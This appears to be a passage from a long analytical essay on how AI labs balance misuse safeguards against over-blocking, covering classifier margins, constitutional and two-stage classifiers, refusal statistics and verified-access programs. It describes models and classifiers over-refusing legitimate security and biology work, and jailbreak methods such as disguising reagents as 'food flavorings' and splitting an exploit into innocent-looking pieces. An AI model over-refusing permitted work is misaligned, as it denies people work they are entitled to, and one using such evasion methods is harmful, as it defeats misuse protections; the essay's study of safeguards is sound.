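For most users this is a strong argument. Suppose better classifiers would have taken another ten weeks. An early release gives about 95% of sessions the new model during those weeks, while a delay gives it to none. Even a biologist whose every question falls back to Opus is no worse off than during a delay, apart from the irritation of seeing other people use Fable. If Anthropic improves the classifiers just as quickly after an early release, everyone gets the better version at the same time either way.

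Anthropic might even improve them more quickly after a release, since users report wrongful blocks and the company can study real traffic. But staff who must respond to newly discovered jailbreaks have less time to work on false positives.

However, the comparison covers only the model's users. A delay also protects potential victims of misuse, because attackers can't jailbreak a model they can't reach. Releasing Fable 5 early with a wide margin was probably more dangerous than not releasing it, so the argument works only if the safeguards kept the added risk small enough. People who think they did can reasonably call the early release good for everyone, but people who doubt it should have preferred a delay, no matter how many users it would have disappointed.

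The argument also rests on the assumption that Anthropic could not have released the model any other way. Anthropic had good reasons to insist on strong safeguards, but it decided for itself how much risk was acceptable, when to launch, and when to start work on the safeguards. Anthropic says it doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before launch by transferring staff from other teams. That was a serious effort, but Mythos Preview was already in use in April, and an earlier start might have produced more precise classifiers by June.

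OpenAI delayed Astra to strengthen its protections and still expected too much friction at release, which suggests that labs don't simply choose between delay and broad blocking. A lab can also release a model to some groups before others, or apply stricter limits only to accounts it considers risky. "Opus for everything" was therefore only one of the alternatives to releasing Fable 5 with a wide margin, though that release may still have been the best choice.

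A bigger problem is that the comparison sets no limit on how much a lab may block. The same argument would still apply if Fable 5 had sent 60% of sessions to Opus, because users would still have been better off than with Opus every time. To justify its margin, a lab has to compare it with a slightly narrower one and ask whether the additional blocks prevent enough harm.

Mowshowitz thinks that avoiding missed attacks requires a lot of mistaken blocks, but not as many as Fable 5's biology classifier produced. He calls the range of biology questions that triggered it "sometimes comically" broad. He wants Anthropic to cut the fallback rate from about 5% of requests to 1%, and then to 0.1%.

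### The objections from defenders

Security professionals ran into the new limits almost immediately. Valentina Palmiotti, a well-known researcher at IBM, complained that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post, according to *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Matt Suiche, another veteran of the field, found that asking the model to write secure code also triggered the safeguards, as SC Media reported. These anecdotes can't establish how often such blocks happened. But the block Suiche described is hard to defend, because a lab worried about cyberattacks should want people to write secure code.

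Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, by founder Katie Moussouris, argues that broad blocking can make everyone less secure. Moussouris points out that Anthropic's new classifier more often interrupts routine coding and debugging, which are defenders' daily work. Most organizations will never qualify for Mythos, and attackers can turn to other models, including open ones anyone can download. Something similar happened in the 1990s, when US rules that treated strong encryption as a munition led browsers to ship with weak encryption, which criminals exploited.

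If Moussouris is right, a false positive in cybersecurity can do far more harm than wasting a few minutes of someone's time, because it might leave a vulnerability in place for an attacker to find. In the rule at the start of this section, C would then include some of the same kind of harm as H, and the lab should block much less.

An organization that has to use a weaker model may miss serious security flaws. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to identify 271 vulnerabilities that it then fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla had earlier found 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148 with help from Opus 4.6. The figures come from different projects, so they don't measure the difference between the models, and the article was about the government's suspension of Fable 5 rather than the model's classifiers.

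OpenAI accepts that its limits will prevent some of this work. OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin replied in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that releasing the same capabilities without appropriate safeguards could make attackers more effective. Anthropic recommended Opus 4.8 to people doing dual-use security work, with fewer restrictions for those it had verified. Both replies make sense, but neither addresses Moussouris's point about the small organizations that never get into a special program.

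The labs' case also depends on attackers being unable to get similar help elsewhere. Schneier (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* that much of a model's hacking ability comes from its harness, the software that gives it tools and directs its work. A company in Prague had reproduced the few Anthropic cybersecurity results that outsiders could verify, using a much smaller and cheaper model with a more sophisticated harness. Another group reported that several cheaper models working together could match Fable's performance. If attackers can do the same, blocking Fable's users prevents less misuse than the labs suppose.

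Anthropic's tests suggest that the underlying model still had a considerable lead in June. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into working attacks, Mythos 5 completed 78% of the available steps, compared with 40% for Opus 4.8 and 34% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But every model ran in the same standard harness, so the test doesn't show how much of the gap a better harness would close. Schneier's objection is strongest for the ordinary vulnerability hunting that falls within the safety margin and weakest for developing difficult exploits.

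Some defenders doubt that a lab can separate defensive work from offensive work. Willison (2026), in *16th June 2026*, quotes a passage that describes defense as a loop of finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix. According to the passage, a lab can't remove that ability without making the model worse at repairing software. Testing is especially hard to separate from offense, because the surest way to show that a flaw matters may be to write code that exploits it. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, used Mythos for this purpose.

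The defenders' objections are weaker in biology. A defender who finds a software flaw can often fix it before an attacker uses it, so giving both sides a better tool might improve security overall. Medical researchers also lose something valuable when an AI lab blocks them, but their work is less likely to offset the danger from a newly designed pathogen within days or weeks. The argument from catastrophe is therefore more convincing for Fable 5's biology block than for its treatment of routine debugging.

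### How long a wide margin should last

Even if a wide margin was the right choice at launch, comparing it with delay justifies it less over time. In June, Anthropic could say that the alternative was to hold the model back while it improved the safeguards. Once it has had months to improve them, it should compare the old margin with what its newer classifiers can do.

Anthropic later narrowed its restrictions, starting with an update to the biology classifier in August, 59 days after launch. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced looser cybersecurity safeguards, which were expected to interrupt users of Claude Code, its programming tool, about 60% less per session. The timing roughly fits the company's estimate that a more precise release would have taken weeks or months.

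Part of the September improvement came from a policy change that let people use Fable 5.1 to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June, in the episode that took the model offline. Three months later, Anthropic was advertising the same general activity as a feature. The change shows that a margin can shrink as well as grow. It also suggests that part of the original block had been unnecessary, or had become so as other models caught up.

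Labs have an incentive to keep a wide margin, because a successful attack would make headlines, while most wrongly blocked users will just move on. Anthropic promised at launch to reduce false positives as quickly as it could, and OpenAI promised to keep adjusting Astra's checks, but neither company set a deadline. A lab could instead announce that an unusually wide margin will expire after, say, 90 days unless new tests justify keeping it. The lab would then have to show that the margin is still needed, instead of waiting for someone else to prove that it isn't.

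Some of the blocking was never meant to be temporary. In September, Fable 5.1 still sent penetration testing and life science research requests to weaker models by design.

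## The view that better classifiers can remove most of the cost

A more optimistic view is that poorly made filters cause most false positives. If a student's homework question sets off a weapons filter, for example, a better filter would let the question through without helping anyone build a weapon. If that is right, labs will seldom have to choose between frustrating their users and risking a catastrophe.

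A drop in false positives doesn't prove this view by itself. A lab can get one by raising the score at which its classifier blocks a request, but the classifier will then miss more harmful requests. A classifier has improved only if it makes fewer errors of one kind without making more of the other, so the evidence has to cover both.

### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic's current classifiers are based on a method that Sharma, Tong and colleagues described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The method starts with a constitution, a plain-English list of what the classifier should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the allowed content includes explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medications, while the blocked content includes help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

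A language model with no safety training then writes requests and answers for every category. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and disguises some with known jailbreaks, and a language model invents new attacks. The lab trains the classifiers on all of this, along with ordinary harmless requests. When its policy changes, it can edit the list and generate new examples. Sharma and colleagues found that including permitted categories in the list was essential for limiting wrongful blocks, presumably because a classifier whose chemistry examples are all dangerous may learn to block chemistry in general.

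The first system used two classifiers. One read the user's request, and the other scored the answer as the model wrote it, so the system could stop an answer partway through.

To test a prototype, Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get a guarded model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got all ten answers at even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

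The team then expanded the list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds and switched to a smaller classifier. With rules for chemical weapons only, the improved version cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, but this is a rough estimate because it amounts to only about 19 conversations. It also added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model. Anthropic has acknowledged that a bounty program produced one universal jailbreak against this generation of classifiers.

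The 0.38% figure applies only to the narrow chemical-weapons rules. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with rules for all four kinds of weapons, the classifiers wrongly blocked about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic, still far less than the prototype's 44%. The improved version also stopped more of the testers' recorded attacks than the prototype had, so the team hadn't reduced false positives just by loosening the filter. However, the testers never got to adapt their attacks to the new version, so it may have been weaker than this comparison suggests.

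### Two stages instead of one

Attackers got around the first system, in some cases by getting the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which was hard for a classifier that read only the answer to detect. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries to this version, about half the rate of the older design (13 in 695,000). But the new classifier needed 50% more computing power.

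Splitting the screening into two stages reduced the computation it needs. The first stage is a probe, which multiplies each of the model's activations by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score. The model has already computed the activations to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe screens every exchange, and the system passes those with high enough scores to the second stage, a small language model trained as a classifier. The system then combines the two scores and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

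A single-stage system blocks everything its classifier flags. In the two-stage design, a flag from the probe only triggers a closer check, so the lab can make the probe very sensitive without blocking every legitimate request it flags. The two stages also tend to make different mistakes, so they work better together than two classifiers of the same kind.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the probe flags 5% of benign requests and the classifier wrongly confirms 2% of those. Out of a million benign requests, the probe sends 50,000 to the classifier, which blocks 1,000, or 0.1% of the total. If the probe blocked requests by itself, it would block all 50,000.

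Recall multiplies in the same way. If the probe flags 98% of harmful requests and the classifier confirms 96% of those, the system catches 0.98 × 0.96, or about 94%. Adding the second stage removes 98% of the false positives, but it lets through about 59 of every 1,000 harmful requests instead of 20.

The calculation works only if the lab measures the second stage on escalated requests, which are harder to judge than average. A classifier that looks nearly perfect on ordinary traffic may do much worse on the benign requests the probe wrongly flagged. The second stage also can't catch anything the probe missed, which is another reason to make the probe sensitive.

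At the base rate in the first section's example, even this system would block more than 100 benign requests for each harmful one it caught.

Anthropic's own results were better than this example. In a December 2025 trial, it ran the two-stage system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, including any correct refusals. Fewer than 1 in 100 escalated exchanges would have been blocked. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The added computation fell to about 1%.

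The new refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for a previous-generation system on production traffic. Anthropic describes the new rate as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, which overstates the progress because those two figures come from classifiers with different rules, tested on different conversations.

Two intermediate designs refused even fewer queries, 0.038% and 0.036%, but they cost more to run and testers found vulnerabilities in them more often. Anthropic instead chose the system that was cheapest to run and hardest to attack. A lab can use a better classifier to reduce false positives, but it can also use the improvement to lower running costs or make attacks harder.

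### Narrow rules and broad rules

Five months after Anthropic published a refusal rate of 0.05%, it launched Fable 5 with classifiers that intervened in just under 5% of sessions. A session can contain many queries, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But much of the difference probably comes from Anthropic wanting to block more. The earlier rules covered weapons, while Fable 5's covered nearly all of biology and a good deal of cybersecurity, plus a safety margin.

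A better classifier can't remove a block that the lab intended. If the rules forbid nearly all biology, even a perfect classifier will block nearly all biologists' requests about their work. To block fewer of them, the lab first has to decide that it can safely allow more, and then build a classifier precise enough to follow the narrower rule.

### The biology rewrite

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution, the set of written rules used to train Fable 5's biology classifier, to describe benign uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products.

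Anthropic expected the change to help most with everyday questions, such as what a lab result or symptom means, and to let health professionals use the model for more clinical work. Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic said this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

The size of the cut is strong evidence that the original block was far broader than it needed to be in the long run. If people asked the same questions before and after the cut, about 85% of biology fallbacks at launch were for requests that Anthropic was willing to answer two months later.

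The announcement gives no figure for the other kind of error, harmful requests that the classifier misses. Anthropic says only that it verified the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. The 85% reduction would be the same even if the old classifier missed 1 harmful request in 1,000 and the new one missed 1 in 100, letting through ten times as many.

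The missing recall figure matters more because the next model was worse at refusing such requests without help from classifiers. Mowshowitz's review of the Fable 5.1 system card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, reports a test in which a simulated user gradually steered the model toward biological weapons. Without the instructions that Anthropic gives the model on Claude.ai, Fable 5 responded appropriately in 94% of conversations and Fable 5.1 in 73%. With those instructions, the rate fell only from 92% to 89%. Anthropic ran these tests without its classifiers, which should catch many of the failures, but outsiders can't work out how many without knowing the new classifier's recall.

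### Blocks on defensive coding

Anthropic published more about cybersecurity, and its system card for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, covers both kinds of error. The classifiers use the two-stage design. A probe escalates anything related to cybersecurity, and a trained language model helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic trained them mainly on long agentic tasks, which it considers the most likely route to widespread abuse.

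The classifiers flagged every harmful request in Anthropic's test set, but a perfect score can also mean that the test has become too easy. In a harder test, Anthropic gave an automated attacker up to 400 calls to the guarded model and let it go back and try again whenever the safeguards blocked it. Its goals included encrypting a victim's files for ransom and exploiting real software flaws. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the attacker succeeded 4.5% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.6% against Fable 5, so the newer safeguards were about as hard to beat as the older ones.

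To measure false positives, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. It used a language model to classify which sessions were purely defensive, such as writing secure code, patching known flaws and responding to break-ins. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but still more than those of Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. Anthropic attributes the remaining gap to a wider safety margin, which it chose because Fable 5.1 is more capable.

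These results are some of the best evidence for the engineering view, because Anthropic blocked much less legitimate work without making the automated attacker noticeably more successful. But the sample leaves out some difficult cases. Anthropic kept only sessions that looked purely defensive, which would exclude a penetration test that mixed attack and defense. The language model that selected the sessions also applied Anthropic's policy, so the results can measure how well the classifiers followed that policy but not whether the policy was reasonable.

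In a separate test, Anthropic examined searches for software vulnerabilities. It distinguishes searching source code, which defenders usually have, from searching compiled programs, which is more typical of attackers. It found that Fable 5.1 blocked fewer defensive searches than Fable 5 and about as many as Opus 5, based on traffic selected by its monitoring probes.

That improvement came partly from the September policy change that allowed searches of source code. Anthropic doesn't say how much of its overall 60% drop in cybersecurity interruptions came from that change and how much from better classifiers. The defensive coding test is better evidence that the classifiers improved, because Anthropic considers defensive coding benign, although the policy change may have helped there too.

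The safeguards still made some mistakes. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a set of 66 difficult tasks in fields such as physics simulation, computer-aided design and mathematical proof. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although both use the same underlying model. Anthropic explained that its cybersecurity safeguards had intervened on some tasks. The blogger paddo (2026) pointed out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that none of the tasks was about cybersecurity.

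The difference amounts to three or four tasks, and each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance may explain some of it. Anthropic also attributed the difference to "earlier, less precise" safeguards, so the finished version may have done better. The result still suggests that specialists in unrelated fields can trigger a cybersecurity filter, a problem that a test of defensive coding would not reveal.

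Mowshowitz thinks ordinary users can now largely ignore the classifiers if they avoid borderline tasks. People whose work consists of such tasks have gained less. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again described a general model with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations doing beneficial work in those fields could apply for the less restricted version through programs Anthropic had recently expanded.

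### Safe completions

OpenAI has tried to reduce over-refusal by changing how its models handle doubtful requests. Its earlier safety training taught models to judge whether a request was acceptable, then either answer or refuse. With GPT-5 in 2025, the company moved to "safe completions", a training method that rewards the model for being as helpful as it can while keeping its answer safe. A user who asks how a certain poison works might get an explanation of the symptoms and treatment, but nothing about how to make it. The model no longer has to guess the user's intent, because the same limited answer is safe whether or not the user means harm.

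Astra made fewer errors of both kinds than GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests, though over-refusal rose in biology. OpenAI says Astra also improved on severe cases where the danger came from the wider context rather than an explicit request, but its safety overview gives no figures. OpenAI may have improved the overall balance and still chosen to be stricter in biology, where a mistake could be catastrophic.

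Safe completions also make over-refusal harder to measure, because a partial answer doesn't count as a refusal. The refusal rate can fall while users get vaguer answers, and the detail left out may be the one the nurse needs.

### When one error replaces the other

Newer safeguards do not always reduce both errors. Claude Sonnet 5 became better at refusing malicious coding requests but also refused more benign ones. Anthropic's broader tests of recent models, which cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, show that the two errors can change in the same direction or in opposite directions. These results are for the models alone, without classifiers.

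| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests, no added instructions | Benign requests refused, no added instructions | Safe responses to harmful requests, on Claude.ai | Benign requests refused, on Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |

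Fable 5 did at least slightly better than Sonnet 5 on every measure, so a model can be safer without refusing more. But the instructions Anthropic adds on Claude.ai made every model safer and more likely to refuse a benign request. Without those instructions, Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign requests but handled harmful ones less safely than any other model in the table. Anthropic says its grading is deliberately strict and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail.

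Sonnet 5's classifiers blocked less defensive coding than Fable 5.1's did, but they missed some of the searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs that Anthropic wanted to stop. The model itself has the opposite problem of refusing legitimate requests.

New attacks can also undo earlier progress, as happened with the filter that Anthropic added after the Amazon episode. Government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreed with Anthropic that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. So even a classifier that is hard to beat can become more burdensome when its developers have to fix a newly discovered weakness quickly. Defensive coding later improved, which suggests that developers can reverse some of the damage, but the improvement took about two months.

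### Requests with identical wording

Some false positives would remain even with unlimited time and training data. Suppose that 1,000 people send exactly the same request for code that exploits a known flaw, and that 990 of them are penetration testers and 10 are criminals. A classifier that reads only the request cannot tell them apart. Blocking every request stops all 10 criminals but also all 990 testers, blocking none lets everyone through, and blocking half at random stops about half of each group. For this request, recall always equals the false positive rate, however good the classifier is.

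Real conversations contain more clues, such as earlier messages and attached files. Anthropic's distinction between source code and compiled programs is one such clue. It separates attackers from defenders fairly well, and the classifier doesn't need to know who is asking. But Anthropic admits that some people search compiled programs for innocent reasons, and an attacker targeting open-source software has the source code too. Attackers can also fake many of the other clues, for example by claiming to have a client's permission.

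An attacker may not need to send a suspicious request. The security firm Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get working exploits out of Fable 5.1, but never got one from that model alone. In 10 sessions, its testers split the job into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, such as a fix for a flaw and a test to check the fix, without showing Fable 5.1 the target or the overall goal. In four of those sessions, a weaker model supplied the critical steps that turned the pieces into an exploit.

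Anthropic expects less capable models could have produced comparable results without Fable's help, so these exploits may not have provided much uplift. But a classifier strict enough to block the pieces of these exploits would also block programmers who ask for fixes and tests every day.

Better classifiers most help people whose requests merely resemble dangerous ones, such as patients, students and ordinary programmers. They help virologists and penetration testers much less, because these users' legitimate requests may match an attacker's word for word. To tell them apart from attackers, a lab needs information from outside the conversation, such as proof of identity.

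## The view that verified users should face fewer restrictions

Supporters of trusted access think the basic mistake is applying one rule to everyone. In the earlier example, 1,000 people ask for the same exploit, of whom 990 are testers and 10 are criminals. If 60% of the testers and one criminal pass an identity check, a lab that answers only verified users helps 594 testers and stops 9 of the 10 criminals. A classifier that reads only the request would have to block 90% of the testers to stop as many criminals.

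The other 396 testers are now slightly worse off. Among the people who haven't passed the check, 1 in 45 is a criminal, compared with 1 in 100 of the original group. The lab therefore has more reason to block these testers, even though none of them has done anything suspicious.

### From application to use

OpenAI announced its program in February 2026 in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, alongside a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The program is now called Daybreak and has two levels. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analyzing malware and checking patches, and Daybreak Red is for penetration testing and developing exploits.

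OpenAI requires individuals who apply for Blue to be at least 18, have a paid plan, and register a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in. Setting up the extra account security signs them out of every device. They then verify their identity and wait for a decision. The verification includes a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Approved users must then turn on Daybreak, which is off by default.

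Anthropic's equivalent, the *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), has three levels. Individuals go through the same kind of ID check that some ordinary Claude users face. Organizations also provide their legal name, address and registration number, and attest to certain security controls. For the middle level, Red Team Access, the controls include background checks and devices that the organization controls. Applicants also need evidence of their security work, and a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. On most of Anthropic's business products, an administrator must then assign the access to particular staff.

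| Level | Who can apply | Main uses | Published target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | None |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organizations | Penetration testing, exploit development | None |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Two days |
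| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users each | Penetration testing, exploit development | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users each | Testing critical systems such as power grids | None |

These are targets, so actual waits may differ. One researcher, writing for AppSec Santa (2026), reported that Claude blocked their work in the morning and Anthropic approved their application the same afternoon. That was soon after the program opened in April, when there were probably fewer applicants.

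### What approval unlocks

Approval for Blue gives users little extra help with advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or getting around a login. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. Blue removed the separate screening systems, but the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialized model available only with Red, completed 95.0%.

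Most of those requests are the kind of work Red is meant for, so the test shows little about how much Blue helps with ordinary defense. It does show that verified users can still face substantial restrictions.

Blue also doesn't reduce refusals on OpenAI's strongest general model. OpenAI had said that Blue users would be next to get Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities, after the first testers. In November, Blue users still had standard safeguards on Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI said it was working on extending access to them. Only Red reduces refusals on those models, and individuals can't apply for it.

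Anthropic is more generous to individuals here. Defense Access includes Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most capable cybersecurity model, although subscribers on the cheaper Pro plan pay extra to use it. This partly answers Moussouris's complaint in June that most organizations would never qualify for Mythos.

Both labs still monitor verified users. Anthropic forbids certain activities at every level, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, and warns that its classifiers may still block permitted work. In an email published by Fintable (2026), its safeguards team told an applicant to report any suspected false positives after approval through a special form, so even approved users may have to contest individual blocks.

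### Glasswing and the life sciences

Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic first released Mythos Preview, worked more like an invitation list, and Anthropic occasionally added partners to it. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Glasswing members move to Specialized Access without new approval for current models. Anthropic reviews all other applicants for that level in depth, in collaboration with the US government.

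Biologists have waited longer than security professionals. When it launched Fable 5 in June, Anthropic promised that a small number of life science researchers would soon get a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards. By late August it had enrolled the first participants in a program developed with the US government, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. In September, Anthropic still expected to open enrollment "soon". None of these announcements gives the number of participants or the waiting time.

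The August announcement also included 10,000 free or discounted Claude subscriptions for scientists, but biologists and chemists who took one could use only Opus-class models for their research. An AI lab needs much longer to decide whether to trust scientists with a more dangerous model than to subsidize their access.

For the first months after Fable 5's launch, nearly all professional biologists were subject to the block and had no exemption. The delay in exempting them may be justified, but it weakens the claim that verification makes broad blocking tolerable.

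### Stricter limits for riskier accounts

A lab can also use account information to tighten restrictions. Astra refuses more dual-use cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI rates as higher risk (see the first section). OpenAI also expanded the context its monitoring covers for high-risk users, which should help it catch someone who spreads an attack over several conversations.

If OpenAI can identify the few accounts most likely to cause trouble, it can restrict those and leave the others alone. For most people this is better than a verification program, because they benefit without filling in a form. But an attacker with a new account and no history may look ordinary, so OpenAI can't relax the general limits very far.

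OpenAI doesn't explain in the announcement how it rates accounts. If a security researcher's normal work raises the account's risk rating, the model will refuse more of that work, and each reworded attempt may raise the rating further. OpenAI could avoid this by counting verified identity in the user's favor, but that would help only researchers who have verified theirs.

### Paperwork, anonymity and stored data

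Trusted access replaces some wrongful blocks with other burdens. Applicants to OpenAI's program spend time on the form and the security setup, and can't know how long the review will take. OpenAI says its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. It also admits that it removed some Blue users' access because of its own technical error, then asked them to reapply without guaranteeing they would get it back.

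The security requirements can later leave users without access. Someone who loses their sign-in devices but has a recovery key must wait 48 hours to recover the account, and someone who also loses the recovery keys may never recover it. At Anthropic, an organization that exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users loses the access in every workspace until it returns to the limit.

Applicants also give up their anonymity. A commentary titled *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's programs to the checks banks run on their customers, in which the bank learns what normal activity looks like and examines riskier customers more closely. It also questions whether Anthropic is acting out of concern for safety or to protect itself from lawsuits, though applicants hand over the same documents either way.

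Data retention affects many people who never apply for verified access. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule covers all traffic on Mythos-class models, including Fable, even when business customers use them through other companies' platforms. Anthropic says it needs the data to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and that the data also helps it find false positives. It promises not to train models on the data, logs every time a person looks at it, and deletes it after 30 days in almost all cases.

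Those protections are useful, but promising to delete data later protects users less than never storing it. A penetration tester's conversations may describe flaws that a client hasn't fixed yet, and anyone who broke into the stored records during those 30 days could read about them. A hospital or law firm may also have promised its clients that no outside company will keep their information.

Anthropic's early application form, *Cyber Use Case*, said that organizations with zero data retention, meaning the lab stores none of their data, weren't eligible for its cybersecurity program. Some can now join by exception, and Anthropic is introducing a system that keeps the data in storage the customer controls. It planned to offer this to enterprise customers first, so a freelancer who also needs confidentiality may have to wait or go without.

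Joining Daybreak doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps a customer's data, and an organization that already has zero data retention can keep it.

### Who gets in

OpenAI's program has grown quickly. In April, Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reported that the company was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. By September, it had thousands of users across 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Anthropic's program pages give no comparable total.

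Neither company lists its rejection rate on its program pages. Most of what outsiders know about admissions comes from the labs and from successful applicants. OpenAI names large participants such as US Bank and the security company Zscaler, and the security vendor Mondoo announced its own admission in *Mondoo Accepted into Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program*. Vendors have good reason to publicize an acceptance and keep quiet about a rejection, so these examples can't show whether the programs treat applicants fairly.

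The published rules show who will have difficulty qualifying. An independent penetration tester can't get the relevant level of access from either lab by applying as an individual. At Anthropic, a testing firm can qualify with a single strong credential, such as recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A small firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certifications, and provide a client reference or similar evidence. A student who wants to learn penetration testing will usually have none of this, and OpenAI doesn't admit anyone under 18 even to Blue.

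An approved firm still needs separate permission from Anthropic to use its access for client work, which is most of what a penetration testing firm does. Anthropic aims to decide on those applications in about a week.

Better evidence won't help some applicants. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers the legal environment an organization operates in, including the risk that someone could force it to hand over access. The policy makes sense if a government could compel a local company to attack foreign systems. But a hospital in that country may then have to defend itself with weaker tools, even though its security team has done nothing wrong.

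The labs also disagree about whom to trust. Anthropic is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on or put them to other uses. OpenAI lists defense and law enforcement organizations among its existing Daybreak users. An applicant's chances of approval therefore depend partly on what the lab considers legitimate work, as well as on the danger the applicant poses.

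Both companies have tried to reach defenders who would struggle to apply on their own. OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support, giving priority to groups such as water utilities, local governments and open-source maintainers. More than 35 partner products and services also let businesses use its cybersecurity models through tools they already have. Anthropic lets approved security firms use Claude on a customer's behalf, provided the customer sees only the finished work.

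This answers Moussouris better than telling small organizations to use a weaker model, because a town's water utility may not need its own penetration testers if it can hire a verified firm. It does less for the freelancer who would otherwise do that work, and the subsidy doesn't relax the eligibility rules.

### Stolen and misused accounts

An identity check establishes who applied, but it can't guarantee that the same person is typing six months later or still has honest intentions. A verified account is also more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one because its safeguards are weaker. For example, one of OpenAI's test requests asked for a tool to get around a Mac's password prompts and decrypt Chrome's saved cookies. GPT-5.6 Sol refused even with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered. A tester might need such a tool for an authorized exercise, but a thief could use it to take over someone's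 accounts.

A program for verified users becomes riskier as it admits more people. For example, if 1% of OpenAI's 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces lost control of an account in a year, attackers would have 20 ways around some of the safeguards without needing a jailbreak. The 1% is hypothetical, and many of those accounts would have only Blue.

The labs therefore have a good reason to require security keys, even though the setup is annoying: a thief who learns a password still can't log in without the physical device. Anthropic also requires organizations with Defense Access to replace API keys, the credentials that let software call a model, at least every seven days. That limits how long a stolen key works, but a thief could still do a lot of damage in a week. OpenAI said in its February announcement that models could already work autonomously for hours or even days. This may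 be why Anthropic is banning long-lived keys at this level from December 15.

OpenAI doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse, but says they greatly reduce the risk when combined with its other safeguards. Its contract makes business customers responsible for everything done with their approved credentials. If someone's use breaks the program's terms and harms a third party, the customer must cover the resulting claims against OpenAI, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. This gives companies a strong reason to protect their accounts. It also moves the financial risk from OpenAI to its customers, and a small firm may reasonably decide the access isn't worth that risk.

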